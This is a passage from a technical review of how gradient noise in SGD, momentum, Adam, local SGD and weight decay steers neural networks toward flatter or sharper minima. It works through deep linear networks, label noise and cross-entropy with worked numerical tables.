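With label noise, Σ is proportional to H if the model has one output. A model with several outputs has a matrix J of output gradients for each example, with one row per output. On the valley, H is the average of JᵀJ. If the label errors have covariance Σ_ε across the outputs, Σ is proportional to the average of JᵀΣ_εJ. Σ is therefore proportional to H when the errors are uncorrelated and equally strong on every output, but not in general.

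In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues work out the consequences for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several trainable matrices in sequence. The labels come from a fixed matrix V, called the teacher, plus random errors with covariance Σ_ε. The errors may be redrawn at every step or fixed in the data. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged, so the network can fit the teacher in infinitely many ways, and there is no upper limit on how sharp these fits can be.

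The main theorem gives a formula for the trace at which SGD settles. The trace depends on the data, the teacher, the number of layers and Σ_ε, but not on the starting weights. Training therefore appears to move toward sharper solutions from a flat start and toward flatter ones from a sharp start. The final solution is the flattest available only if the label noise is equal in all outputs. Earlier theorems about label noise covered models with one output, where the noise cannot differ between outputs.

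The simplest case has two inputs and two outputs. The teacher is the identity matrix, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the label errors have variance 1 on the first output and σ² on the second. The flattest fit has a trace of 8 with two layers and 16 with four. Evaluating the theorem's formula gives:

| σ | Trace, two layers | Relative to flattest | Trace, four layers | Relative to flattest |
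|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.07 | 17.6 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 44 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 146 | 18 | 365 | 23 |

The excess grows roughly in proportion to σ and depends only weakly on depth. The largest eigenvalue behaves similarly, so the sharpening is not limited to the trace.

The two-layer network shows where the sharpening comes from. At σ = 10, one hidden unit carries the signal for the quiet output and another carries the signal for the noisy one. The first unit is also connected to the noisy output. The weight on that connection should be zero, but noise repeatedly pushes it away from zero, and pushes it further when the unit is more active. SGD reduces the unit's activity by shrinking its input weights. To preserve the fit, the unit's weight to the quiet output must grow, and the square of that weight reaches 7.1, compared with 1 in the flattest solution.

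Xu and colleagues tested the prediction in linear networks, in two-layer ReLU networks that learned from a teacher network or from handwritten digits, and in a wider set of models, including a recurrent network and a transformer. In all of these, more unequal label noise gave sharper solutions, for both regression and classification. They measured sharpness as the trace divided by its value under equal noise. This ratio levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

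They also switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, and the sharpening stopped. Full-batch descent can sharpen a network for other reasons on its way to the valley, so the switch was needed to show that this sharpening depends on gradient noise. The result does not show which property of the noise matters, because every theory of noise-driven drift predicts it.

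Xu and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism may help explain why transformers become sharper as they train on text. A common word such as "the" is often much easier to predict than a noun, so the effective label noise differs greatly between outputs. Their theory covers only small learning rates and where SGD ends up, not the path it takes. They note that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening, which would fit with finite steps giving extra weight to large eigenvalues.

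### Does SGD minimise gradient fluctuation?

The theorem on deep linear networks does not come from solving SGD's equations of motion. Xu and colleagues start from earlier work in which SGD behaves like descent on the modified loss

L + (η/4) · average of ‖∇L̂‖²

where the average runs over minibatches. The added term is η/4 times the gradient fluctuation. As η goes to zero, the minimum of the modified loss lies at the point of the valley where the gradient fluctuation is smallest. With label noise of unequal strength, the fluctuation differs from the sharpness because it counts each output in proportion to its noise. In the two-layer example with σ = 10 and batches of one, moving from the flattest fit to the predicted one lowers the fluctuation from 404 to 313 and raises the trace from 8 to 18.7.

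On the valley the full gradient is zero, so the gradient fluctuation is the trace of Σ. The premise therefore implies a drift of −(η²/4)∇ tr Σ along the valley. When Σ = cH, this is exactly the drift in the limit theorem. The loss ½h(y)x², with noise of variance s across the valley, shows that other noise gives different results. The table omits the common factor −(η²c/4), so a positive entry means a drift toward lower h where h′ is positive.

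| Noise variance s | Drift in the limit theorem | Drift if SGD minimises gradient fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| ch | h′ | h′ |
| c | h′/h | 0 |
| ch² | hh′ | 2hh′ |
| c/h | h′/h² | −h′/h² |

Constant isotropic noise fluctuates equally everywhere, so the premise predicts no drift, but the limit theorem predicts a drift toward a lower log-determinant. In the last row, the two predictions have opposite signs. The premise also fails for the thirteen-example model of Damian and colleagues. With batches of one, the gradient fluctuation is 12/13 at every point of the circle, to leading order in η, so a rule based on the fluctuation wrongly predicts that SGD does not drift.

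The result for linear networks still holds, because the premise follows from an exact identity in that case. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights by k and dividing its output weights by k leaves every output of the network unchanged, so this is a move along the valley. The gradient on the input weights shrinks by a factor of k, and the gradient on the output weights grows by the same factor. The sum of their squared lengths is smallest when the two are equal on average.

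SGD stops drifting at the same place. Let g_in and g_out be the minibatch gradients on the unit's input and output weights. One step changes the squared length of the input weights minus that of the output weights by exactly

η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²)

This generalises Hofmann's identity for the model f = u·v. Only these η² terms change the difference, and they average to zero when the two gradients have equal mean squared length. In the two-layer example with σ = 10, the two mean squares are both 14.2 for the unit that feeds the quiet output and both 142 for the other unit. The same argument applies to any rescaling that leaves the output unchanged on every example. In a deep linear network with square, invertible layers, these rescalings make up the whole valley.

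Individual hidden units in ReLU networks can also be rescaled, so the identity fixes the balance between each unit's input and output weights. The valleys of these networks also contain directions that change what the network computes on new inputs. The identity does not apply to those directions, so the limit theorem is the better guide there, at least for noise that is independent from step to step. Shuffled SGD may be closer to the premise, because it tends to reduce the trace of the gradient covariance in flat directions.

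## Does ordinary minibatch noise still act once the loss is zero?

With squared loss, minibatch noise disappears when the model fits the training data exactly, and plain SGD with a small learning rate stops there. Many training runs never reach an exact fit, though, and the remaining noise can still cause a drift.

### Why the noise vanishes at an exact fit

Under squared loss, each example's gradient is its residual, fᵢ − yᵢ, times the output gradient ∇fᵢ. The residuals are all zero on Γ, so Σ = 0 there. Every term in Li and colleagues' limiting equation contains a part of Σ, so the equation reduces to dY = 0.

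Shalova and colleagues proved this for a version of SGD in which each example enters the batch independently with probability B/n. Over 1/η² steps, the weights stay at the point of Γ that gradient flow would have reached. Random batches do matter if label noise is also present, because they multiply its covariance by n/B. Full-batch training with label errors of variance σ² has c = σ²/n, so the product is the familiar c = σ²/B. (The corollary for this case prints the square root of the multiplying factor, but its proof gives the factor itself.)

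### Noise that shrinks with the loss

Just outside the valley, the residuals are small but not zero. In *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, Wojtowytsch (2021) showed that the variance of the minibatch noise is then at most a constant times the loss, provided the output gradients ∇fᵢ are bounded. If the squared length of the full gradient is also at least a fixed multiple of the loss, SGD with a small constant learning rate converges to a single point, and the average loss falls by a constant proportion at every step. By contrast, under noise of constant strength, SGD settles at a point only if the learning rate falls toward zero.

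The loss ½h(y)x² shows how far the weights move before they stop. Suppose that every example has zero loss at x = 0 but that the curvature differs between examples, with a variance of κ times the square of its mean. Each step multiplies x by a random factor, and the average of x² shrinks by the factor (1 − ηh)² + η²h²κ/B. Adding up the slope along the valley over all steps gives a total change in y of about

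−(h′x₀²/4h) / (1 − ½ηh(1 + κ/B))

where x₀ is the starting distance from the valley. Take h = 1 + y², x₀ = 0.5, y = 2 and η = 0.01. Gradient flow lowers y by 0.050, full-batch descent by 0.051, and SGD with κ = 1 and batches of one by 0.053. Minibatch noise therefore adds about 0.0013 in total. Label noise with c = 1 moves y that far in 13 steps and then keeps going.

The small extra movement can add up if the loss falls slowly. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) ties the effect of SGD's noise to training speed: the more slowly the loss falls, the more the solution differs from that of gradient descent. A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, u_j·v_j. Hofmann's identity for the model f = u·v extends to it directly. A step on one example with residual r and input x_j multiplies the imbalance u_j² − v_j² by

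1 − η²r²x_j²

The total shrinkage of the imbalance depends on the sum of r² over the run, which is twice the sum of the losses on the sampled examples. For η = 0.01 and x_j = 1, an average loss of 0.1 shrinks the imbalance by 2 per cent over 1,000 steps and by 86 per cent over 100,000. Full-batch descent shrinks it less because each step averages r·x_j over the data, and positive and negative values partly cancel. Smaller imbalances favour solutions with a smaller sum of |u_j·v_j|, which tend to use few inputs.

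### When the noise sustains itself

If η or the curvature is large enough, noise that shrinks with the loss can prevent the loss from reaching zero. The covariance of minibatch noise is approximately the average of 2ℓᵢ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, divided by B. If the size of an example's loss is unrelated to its output gradient, the average splits into two factors, and

Σ ≈ (2L/B) H

This has the form cH, with c = 2L/B. From the earlier balance between kicks and restoring slope, such noise keeps up fluctuations of variance ηc/(2 − ηhᵢ) in a direction of curvature hᵢ. These fluctuations produce an average loss of L multiplied by

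q = (η/B) Σᵢ hᵢ/(2 − ηhᵢ)

If q is below 1, the noise adds back too little loss to sustain itself, so the loss and the noise both shrink to zero. If q is above 1, the loss grows and SGD cannot settle at that point. When η times the curvature is small, q is about η tr H/(2B), so SGD can settle only where tr H is below about 2B/η.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, proved a bound that does not need the approximation for Σ to hold exactly. They define a factor μ that measures how strongly the noise concentrates in steep directions, relative to the loss. It equals 1 when the approximation is exact. The noise in one step adds η²μ‖H‖²L/B to the average loss, where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If this exceeds L, the loss grows. SGD can therefore settle only where

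‖H‖ ≤ √(B/μ)/η

and it leaves sharper points exponentially fast. The bound contains neither the number of parameters nor the number of examples. Their measurements on four types of model, from linear networks to convolutional ones, gave values of μ well above zero throughout training. For the convolutional networks, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew by more than a factor of 100.

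| Learning rate η | Batch size B | Limit on the trace, 2B/η | Limit on ‖H‖, for μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 2,560 | 113 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 25,600 | 1,130 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 256,000 | 11,300 |

A high learning rate therefore rules out sharp parts of the valley even for plain SGD with squared loss. But within the stable part, nothing pushes SGD toward flatter fits, and at small learning rates nearly every fit is stable.

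Wojtowytsch studied the same threshold in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021), using a continuous model in which the noise has variance σL in every direction. In a valley with k normal directions of equal curvature h, the gradient lowers the logarithm of the distance from the valley by ηh per step. The noise raises it by about (k − 2)η²σh/4, because in many dimensions most random steps are nearly perpendicular to the displacement and so increase the distance. The two effects balance at ησ = 4/(k − 2). (The paper's diffusion equation treats the noise as twice as strong, so its threshold is 2/(k − 2).) Well below the threshold, Wojtowytsch expects the weights to collapse onto a nearby point of the valley that depends on where they started. Just above it, there is an equilibrium distribution that lies close to the valley and favours its flat parts,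 but Wojtowytsch did not prove that SGD reaches it.

The formula in the paper's theorem is the integral for the volume of an ellipsoid and equals 1/√(det₊ H), so the preference is for a low log-determinant, as with isotropic noise of constant strength. The paper presents this preference as a new measure of flatness. Its model also spreads noise over all directions, whereas minibatch noise is confined to at most n directions.

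### What keeps the noise alive

Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to plain SGD on a data set that contains each example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. No model can fit both copies. The best output is y, which leaves residuals of δ and −δ and a loss of ½δ². With batches of one, the noise covariance is δ²H, and SGD drifts toward a lower trace of H without artificial noise. Blanc and colleagues suggest that the same could happen on any data set so hard to fit that SGD's updates stay large over many steps.

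Real data sets can contain such conflicts, for example when two people label near-identical images differently, but the conflicts are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose the examples have perpendicular output gradients and only a tenth of them have conflicting labels. The noise then acts only along the gradients of those examples, and the drift lowers only their share of the trace. The rest of the trace may rise, as it can when label noise differs between outputs. In the thirteen-example model of Damian and colleagues, conflicting targets make SGD circle the valley.

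**Cross-entropy.** This loss is never exactly zero, so its gradients never vanish, but they become small quickly. Consider a classifier with two classes that gives the correct class the probability p on every example. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is 1 − p in size, and the curvature is p(1 − p). The ratio of noise variance to curvature is therefore

c = (1 − p)/(pB)

With a batch size of one, c is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.010 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. For confident predictions, c is almost exactly the loss divided by the batch size B.

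The drift slows as the fit improves. For a linear classifier that separates the classes, the loss after k steps is roughly 1/(ηk), so the sum of η²c grows only as (η/B) ln k. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the imbalance halves when this sum reaches 0.69. With η = 0.01 and B = 32, the sum reaches only about 0.004 after a million steps. The weights also keep growing, so they never converge to a point where the limit theorem would apply.

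Many image classifiers train with data augmentation, using randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a common recipe allows 81 shifts and 2 orientations, which turns 50,000 images into 8.1 million. With ten outputs, an exact fit under squared loss must satisfy 81 million equations. A network with 11 million parameters generally could not satisfy them all, so some residuals, and some noise, would remain. The residuals may be small, because copies of the same image resemble each other. If the network does fit every copy, the noise vanishes as before.

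Weight decay pulls the weights slightly off the valley, which leaves a residual. In the model f = u·v with target 1, adding the penalty ½β(u² + v²) moves the minimum to u² = v² = 1 − β, where the residual is −β. This residual produces noise with c of about β²/B. At η = 0.1 and β = 0.0005, the resulting drift is at least 40,000 times slower than the penalty's own motion along the valley toward smaller weights. Under squared loss, the noise therefore persists but has little effect. Weight decay matters more with cross-entropy, because it stops the weights from growing, so the probabilities stay below 1 and the noise settles at a steady level.

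### Wei and Schwab's networks

In 2019, Wei and Schwab found that the trace fell along chains of low-loss solutions in two standard image classifiers, Preact-ResNet18 and VGG16. They trained each network with batches of 500 for 150 passes through the data. If the straight line between two neighbouring solutions crossed a region of higher loss, they added the solution from halfway between the two points in training, and repeated this until no such region remained. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same result. The trace continued to fall slightly even when the loss on unseen images rose.

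In a further experiment, they started from deliberately poor solutions. They split the training sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) into 40,000 examples with correct labels and the rest with shuffled labels. They trained a network on all the examples until it converged, then used noise-free descent on only the correct examples to reach a minimum on those. From there they ran SGD on the correct examples. Although the training loss was already low, the weights kept moving, the loss on unseen images fell, and the trace again decreased on average.

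These experiments show that SGD can move through connected regions of low loss toward a lower trace, but they do not identify the cause. The noise-free descent stopped at a small positive loss, so the solutions it produced were close to the valley but not on it, and some minibatch noise remained. The solutions reached after training on shuffled labels may also have been too sharp to be stable for SGD, in which case SGD would leave them even without a steady drift. The trace also depends on the remaining loss. Wei and Schwab report similar results for ordinary cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks as the predictions become more confident, so part of a fall in the trace could come from a better fit.

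### The assumption that noise follows curvature

Wei and Schwab's explanation of the falling trace needs Σ to be proportional to H. For a loss of the form −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, they split the Hessian into two parts:

H = average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − average of ∇²pᵢ/pᵢ

When the full gradient is small, the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ is proportional to Σ. Wei and Schwab keep this average and drop the other part of H. They argue that only the dropped part could give H negative eigenvalues, and that those are tiny in trained networks. But a matrix can be large without having negative eigenvalues. In the two-class classifier at p = 0.99, the curvature with respect to the score is 0.0099, of which the part they keep contributes 0.0001 and the part they drop contributes 0.0098, or 99 per cent.

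The experiments used smoothed labels, which set the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, so that the loss has a minimum at finite weights. The proportionality still fails, because at an exact fit the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed targets on every example, so every ∇ℓᵢ is zero. The noise therefore vanishes there, as it does under squared loss, while H stays positive.

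The proportionality with c = 1/B holds if the labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives the first of two classes probability p, the label is that class with probability p, and the average squared slope is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which equals the curvature. Training labels are fixed, so this doesn't describe a network that has learned to predict them confidently.

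### Measurements from 2026

Zhang and colleagues measured how the noise relates to curvature in trained networks, one fully connected layer at a time. The cross-entropy networks had reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and the squared-loss networks more than 95 per cent. Within each layer, the noise variance along the 1,000 steepest principal directions of H closely followed a power law,

Σᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ

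The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared loss and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. It was lower in layers closer to the output, so a network with several layers may not follow a single power law.

The noise also lined up with the principal directions of H. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the average correlation between the noise in two different principal directions was about 0.07. A random rotation of the same noise would give about 0.2.

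Zhang and colleagues trace the exponent to the Hessians of individual examples. H is the average of these matrices, whereas Σ is approximately proportional to the average of their squares, which gives more weight to examples with high curvature. Under cross-entropy, the Hessians of the highest-curvature examples also tend to line up with the steepest directions of H. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each example's largest curvature with the average value, the exponent for cross-entropy dropped toward 1, while the results for squared loss hardly changed. They also prove that if no example's Hessian has negative eigenvalues, γ lies between 1 and 2 wherever a power law fits.

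The ratio of noise to curvature governs the drift. With γ = 1.4, this ratio is about 6 times as high in one direction as in another with 1/100 of the curvature. With γ = 1, the ratio is the same in every direction, so the evidence for Wei and Schwab's assumption about the shape of the noise is strongest for squared loss.

The exponent doesn't determine the strength of the noise. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but Σ by 100, so the factor relating them must scale with the loss, as it does in Σ ≈ (2L/B)H. Zhang and colleagues' formula also cannot hold at an exact fit, because the average of the squared Hessians is positive there and Σ is zero. They assume a minimum where some examples have nonzero gradients.

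### When plain SGD drifts and when it stops

If the minibatch noise has a covariance of roughly cH, where H is the Hessian of the loss, each step of plain SGD adds η²c to the progress along the valley. Under squared loss, c is about 2L/B, where L is the training loss and B is the batch size. At a constant learning rate η, the distance SGD drifts therefore depends on the sum of the training loss over all steps.

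On the hyperbola uv = 1, for example, with η = 0.1 and B = 128, label errors of variance 1 halve the imbalance in about 8,900 steps. Minibatch noise of strength 2L/B would take about 440,000 steps, or about 1,100 passes through 50,000 examples, if the loss stayed at 0.01. At a loss of 0.0001, it would take about 44 million steps.

If the loss levels off above zero, as it does with conflicting labels, the sum keeps growing and SGD keeps drifting, though not always toward lower sharpness. If the loss falls exponentially to zero, as it does under squared loss with a stable exact fit, the sum is finite and the extra movement from noise is proportional to η. Cross-entropy without weight decay is an intermediate case, where the drift never quite stops but soon becomes too slow to matter at a small learning rate. Li and colleagues' theorem therefore predicts a lasting drift for plain SGD only when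 something prevents an exact fit.

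## Do momentum, Adam and other training methods change the drift?

Few large networks train with plain SGD. Momentum changes the speed of the drift but, at small learning rates, not its direction. Adam changes which measure of sharpness the drift lowers. Averaging several separately trained copies of a network strengthens the drift relative to the random wandering. Normalisation layers combined with weight decay can produce a drift without gradient noise.

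### Momentum

With momentum, each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L̂(wₖ) + β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

With momentum β, a single gradient moves the weights by η times its length on the first step, ηβ times on the next, then ηβ², and so on. These factors add up to η/(1 − β), the effective learning rate, which is 10η at the common setting β = 0.9.

Damian and colleagues extended their label-noise analysis to momentum and found that the regularisation weight λ becomes ησ²/(B(1 − β)). At β = 0.9, this is ten times its value without momentum. The drift per step is 100 times larger, because momentum also accumulates the small pushes along the valley over many steps. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 10η would have the same λ and the same drift, so these increases come from the higher effective learning rate, not from a separate benefit of momentum.

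*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* compares SGD with and without momentum at equal effective learning rates. Over 1/η² steps, both approach the same limiting diffusion, for any noise covariance and also when the learning rate varies during training. The result still holds if β moves toward 1 as η falls, as long as 1 − β shrinks more slowly than η.

Momentum averages gradients, which makes each step less noisy, but this should barely weaken the drift because the total noise over many steps is almost unchanged. At β = 0.9 and equal effective learning rates, the variance of a single step is only 1/19 of its value under plain SGD. However, neighbouring steps share much of the same noise, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. On a constant slope, the total variance after any number of steps is lower than plain SGD's by less than the variance of 11 plain SGD steps,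 which is about 0.1 per cent of the total over 10,000 steps.

The two methods do differ at larger learning rates. With momentum, the regulariser of Damian and colleagues is

R = −((1 + β)/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/(2(1 + β)))

(The paper omits the minus sign, which would turn the penalty on sharpness into a reward.) In a direction of curvature h, finite steps now speed up the drift by 2/(2 − ηh/(1 + β)) instead of 2/(2 − ηh). At equal effective rates the gap is wide:

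| Effective rate × curvature | Speed-up, plain SGD | Speed-up, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | unstable | 1.4 |
| 30 | unstable | 4.8 |

Momentum therefore removes most of the extra pressure on steep directions, so the drift lowers something close to the trace. Training with momentum also stays stable until the product in the first column reaches 38, compared with 2 for plain SGD, which allows a much higher effective learning rate and a much faster drift.

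The experiments in the 2023 paper are consistent with this. On ImageNet, a large image data set, plain SGD at the matched learning rate did as well as SGD with momentum at a batch size of 1,024. Plain SGD fell behind at larger batch sizes, where the best learning rate is higher. In fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large on five text tasks, momentum changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Momentum was clearly better in a large-batch run on CIFAR-10, but cutting the step size while raising the gradient noise to keep the noise's total effect constant closed most of the gap. Momentum's advantage there seems to come from allowing large steps, not from reducing noise.

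### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one, written q here, of its squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by

−η × (average gradient)/(√q + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual memory settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the averages reach back about 10 and 1,000 steps. On the valley the gradient averages zero, so q settles near the variance of the gradient noise. Adam then takes small steps in parameters with noisy gradients and large steps in quiet ones.

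*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* describes the slow motion by two coupled equations. One moves the weights along the valley. Like the limiting diffusion of SGD, it has a random part and a drift, but the multipliers 1/(√q + ε) rescale both the noise and the descent that returns the weights to the valley. The other equation updates q:

dq/dt = ((1 − β₂)/η²)(diag Σ − q)

The vector diag Σ contains each parameter's noise variance, so q follows the noise at the current position with a delay. Neither equation contains β₁, which agrees with the result for momentum.

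The proof keeps the ratio (1 − β₂)/η² fixed as η goes to zero. At η = 0.001, a ratio of 1 would require β₂ = 0.999999. The default β₂ of 0.999 gives a ratio of 1,000, so q adapts within about a thousandth of a unit of time. This suggests that the delay is negligible, but the theorem does not cover a ratio that grows as η falls. The theorem also leaves out weight decay, which is part of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

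**Adam's measure of sharpness.** Under label noise, Σ = cH, so the noise in parameter j has variance cHⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. If ε is negligible, the multiplier for that parameter is 1/√(cHⱼⱼ). The fluctuations across the valley are no longer equally wide in every direction, because parameters with larger multipliers fluctuate more. As a result, the slope along the valley counts the change in each Hⱼⱼ with a weight of 1/√Hⱼⱼ. Since the derivative of √Hⱼⱼ is half the derivative of Hⱼⱼ divided by √Hⱼⱼ, Adam lowers

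√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + … + √H_DD

while SGD lowers the trace, H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_DD. Strictly, the paper proves that the slow motion can stop only where this sum of square roots has no slope along the valley.

On the hyperbola uv = 1, the diagonal entries are v² and u², so Adam lowers |u| + |v|. On the positive branch, this sum is smallest at (1, 1), as is the trace. For small η, the difference u − v shrinks by a fraction η²/2 per step regardless of label noise strength, because Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of its noise. At η = 0.001, the difference halves in about 1.4 million steps. At the same learning rate, SGD with c = 0.01 needs 69 million steps to halve its imbalance, although equal learning rates do not mean equal step sizes for the two methods.

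In other models, SGD and Adam end up at different minima, because Adam's measure depends on how the curvature lines up with individual parameters. Suppose H has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The trace is 4 however the steep direction is oriented, but the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries is 2 if the steep direction coincides with one parameter and 2.83 if it lies halfway between two. Adam therefore drifts toward points in the valley where the curvature is concentrated in few parameters.

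Adam's preference helps in sparse linear regression. The 2025 paper trained a diagonal linear network with 10,000 coefficients, of which only 50 were truly nonzero. Each coefficient wⱼ was a difference of two squared weights. In this model, minimising the trace favours a small sum of |wⱼ|, while minimising Adam's measure favours a small sum of √|wⱼ|, which rewards sparsity more strongly. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 1.41. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly toward zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as the data set grew.

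The change of measure may not fully explain this difference. The paper also tested variants of Adam that divide by q^p instead of √q, with p from 0.01 to 0.9. These variants lower the sum of Hⱼⱼ^(1−p), which is close to the trace of H when p is near zero. Even with a small p, the test loss dropped as suddenly as it did with Adam.

Adam did worse than SGD at matrix sensing, the recovery of a low-rank matrix, when the model was a product of two or five trainable matrices and was trained with label noise. The two methods reached similar training errors, but Adam ended with a lower sum of square roots, a higher trace and a higher test error. A low trace favours low rank in this model. Rank does not depend on the coordinates used to write the matrix, so a preference for curvature in few parameters has no obvious benefit.

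### Batch size and Adam's memory

The slow equations describe Adam after it reaches the valley. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analysed a shorter period of about 1/η steps, while the full gradient g is still substantial. They approximated Adam by a method without memory and averaged over the order of the data. This leaves a small correction to each step, which mainly raises or lowers the sum of |gⱼ|. The sum is another kind of sharpness, because it measures how much the loss can rise when every parameter changes by a small fixed amount.

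Without minibatch noise, the strength of the correction is

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

which equals 9 − 999 = −990 at the default settings. The negative sign means that full-batch Adam tends toward sharper regions. Setting β₂ equal to β₁ removes the effect.

Minibatch noise adds terms that grow with the noise scale divided by the batch size. The noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient, which makes it the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the effect of β₂ reverses at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. A higher β₂ favours flatter regions when batches are much smaller than this and sharper regions when they are much larger. If the noise scale were 1,000, the better choice for reaching flatter regions would be β₂ = 0.999 for batches well below 2,000 and a value near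 0.9 for batches well above 2,000.

Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in the best validation scores of a small language model trained until it overfitted. The reversal also appeared in the sharpness of a model with 280 million parameters after a single pass through about 25 billion tokens (word fragments). Their derivation drops several terms and replaces the parameters' individual noise ratios with a single average, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

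In a valley with persistent noise, g approaches zero and the noise scale grows without limit, so every batch counts as small. The expansion assumes weak noise, so it becomes unreliable there, but it agrees qualitatively with the slow equations that enough noise turns Adam's bias toward flatter regions.

### Local SGD

In local SGD, K machines, called workers, each take M steps with batches of B/K examples and then average their weights. The original purpose was to reduce communication, but Gu and colleagues showed that local SGD also strengthens the drift.

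Each worker uses batches of B/K, so its gradient noise has K times the variance it would have with batches of B. The variance of its fluctuations across the valley grows by the same factor, and so does its drift. Averaging the workers cancels most of their independent random motion, including the random walk along the valley, but not the drift, which points the same way for all of them. Local SGD therefore has the drift of SGD with batches of B/K and the random walk of SGD with batches of B.

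The full factor of K takes time to develop. Averaging also shrinks the fluctuations, which need about 1/(ηh) steps to widen again in a direction of curvature h. Over a round of M steps, the contribution of that direction to the drift grows by the factor

1 + (K − 1)ψ(2ηMh), with ψ(x) = (e^(−x) − 1 + x)/x

For eight workers and η = 0.01, the factors are:

| Local steps M | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
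|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

Steep directions gain first, so for moderate M, local SGD changes which measure of sharpness the drift reduces as well as the drift's speed, and penalises large eigenvalues more than the trace does. When M is very large, every direction gains the full factor and, with label noise, the measure returns to the trace. The theory stops applying if M is too large, because the workers move further from the valley between averages.

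Gu and colleagues also proved that local SGD and ordinary SGD stay within roughly √η of each other for about the first 1/η steps. Any benefit from the drift should therefore require a small learning rate, a long run, and a number of local steps that grows at least as fast as 1/η.

Their 2023 experiments on two image classifiers were consistent with this. They continued training partly trained networks at SGD's best learning rate, with total batches of 4,096 on CIFAR-10 and 8,192 on ImageNet. Local SGD raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with 750 local steps, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet, with 26 local steps. The gain disappeared at high learning rates, and local SGD did worse in the first few passes through the data. Cutting the learning rate also removed the gain if M stayed the same, but increasing M restored it.

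These results helped settle a dispute about when to switch from SGD to local SGD. Switching early meant using a high learning rate, while switching late left too few steps. The results are only indirect evidence for a stronger drift, because the link from drift to accuracy is a hypothesis that the paper does not prove.

### Normalisation layers and weight decay

In a network with normalisation layers, the length of the weight vector affects only how far each step turns it. A step has the same effect on the vector's direction as a step with learning rate η/‖w‖², here called the angular rate, would have on a vector of length 1. Weight decay with factor ω shortens the weights by a fraction ηω per step, which raises the angular rate.

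Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, showed that full-batch gradient descent then drifts toward lower curvature without any noise. Near the valley the gradient almost vanishes, so weight decay shortens the weights, which raises the angular rate. Let h₁ be the largest eigenvalue of H, measured at unit length. Once the angular rate passes 2/h₁, each step overshoots the valley in the steepest direction, and the displacement x changes sign and grows. The gradient grows with x, and because it is perpendicular to the weight vector, each step lengthens the weights, which brings the angular rate back below 2/h₁. The oscillation then dies down and the cycle repeats.

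A short calculation gives the speed. At an angular rate of 2/h₁, a displacement x produces a step of 2x, which raises the squared length of the weights by a fraction 4x². Weight decay removes a fraction 2ηω per step, so the two balance when x² averages ηω/2. The slope along the valley is ½x²∇h₁, as it was for fluctuations caused by noise. Multiplying by the angular rate gives an average change per step of

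−(ηω/2) ∇ ln h₁, taken along the valley

This holds where ln h₁ changes gently. Where it is steep, ln h₁ falls by at most about 2ηω per step.

The oscillation causes drift, as noise does in label-noise SGD, but it runs only along the steepest direction, so it lowers the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace. The drift takes about 1/(ηω) steps instead of 1/η². Unlike the oscillation in Hofmann's noiseless example, this one never stops permanently, because weight decay keeps raising the angular rate. Descent in infinitely small steps has no bias toward flatter minima, with or without weight decay.

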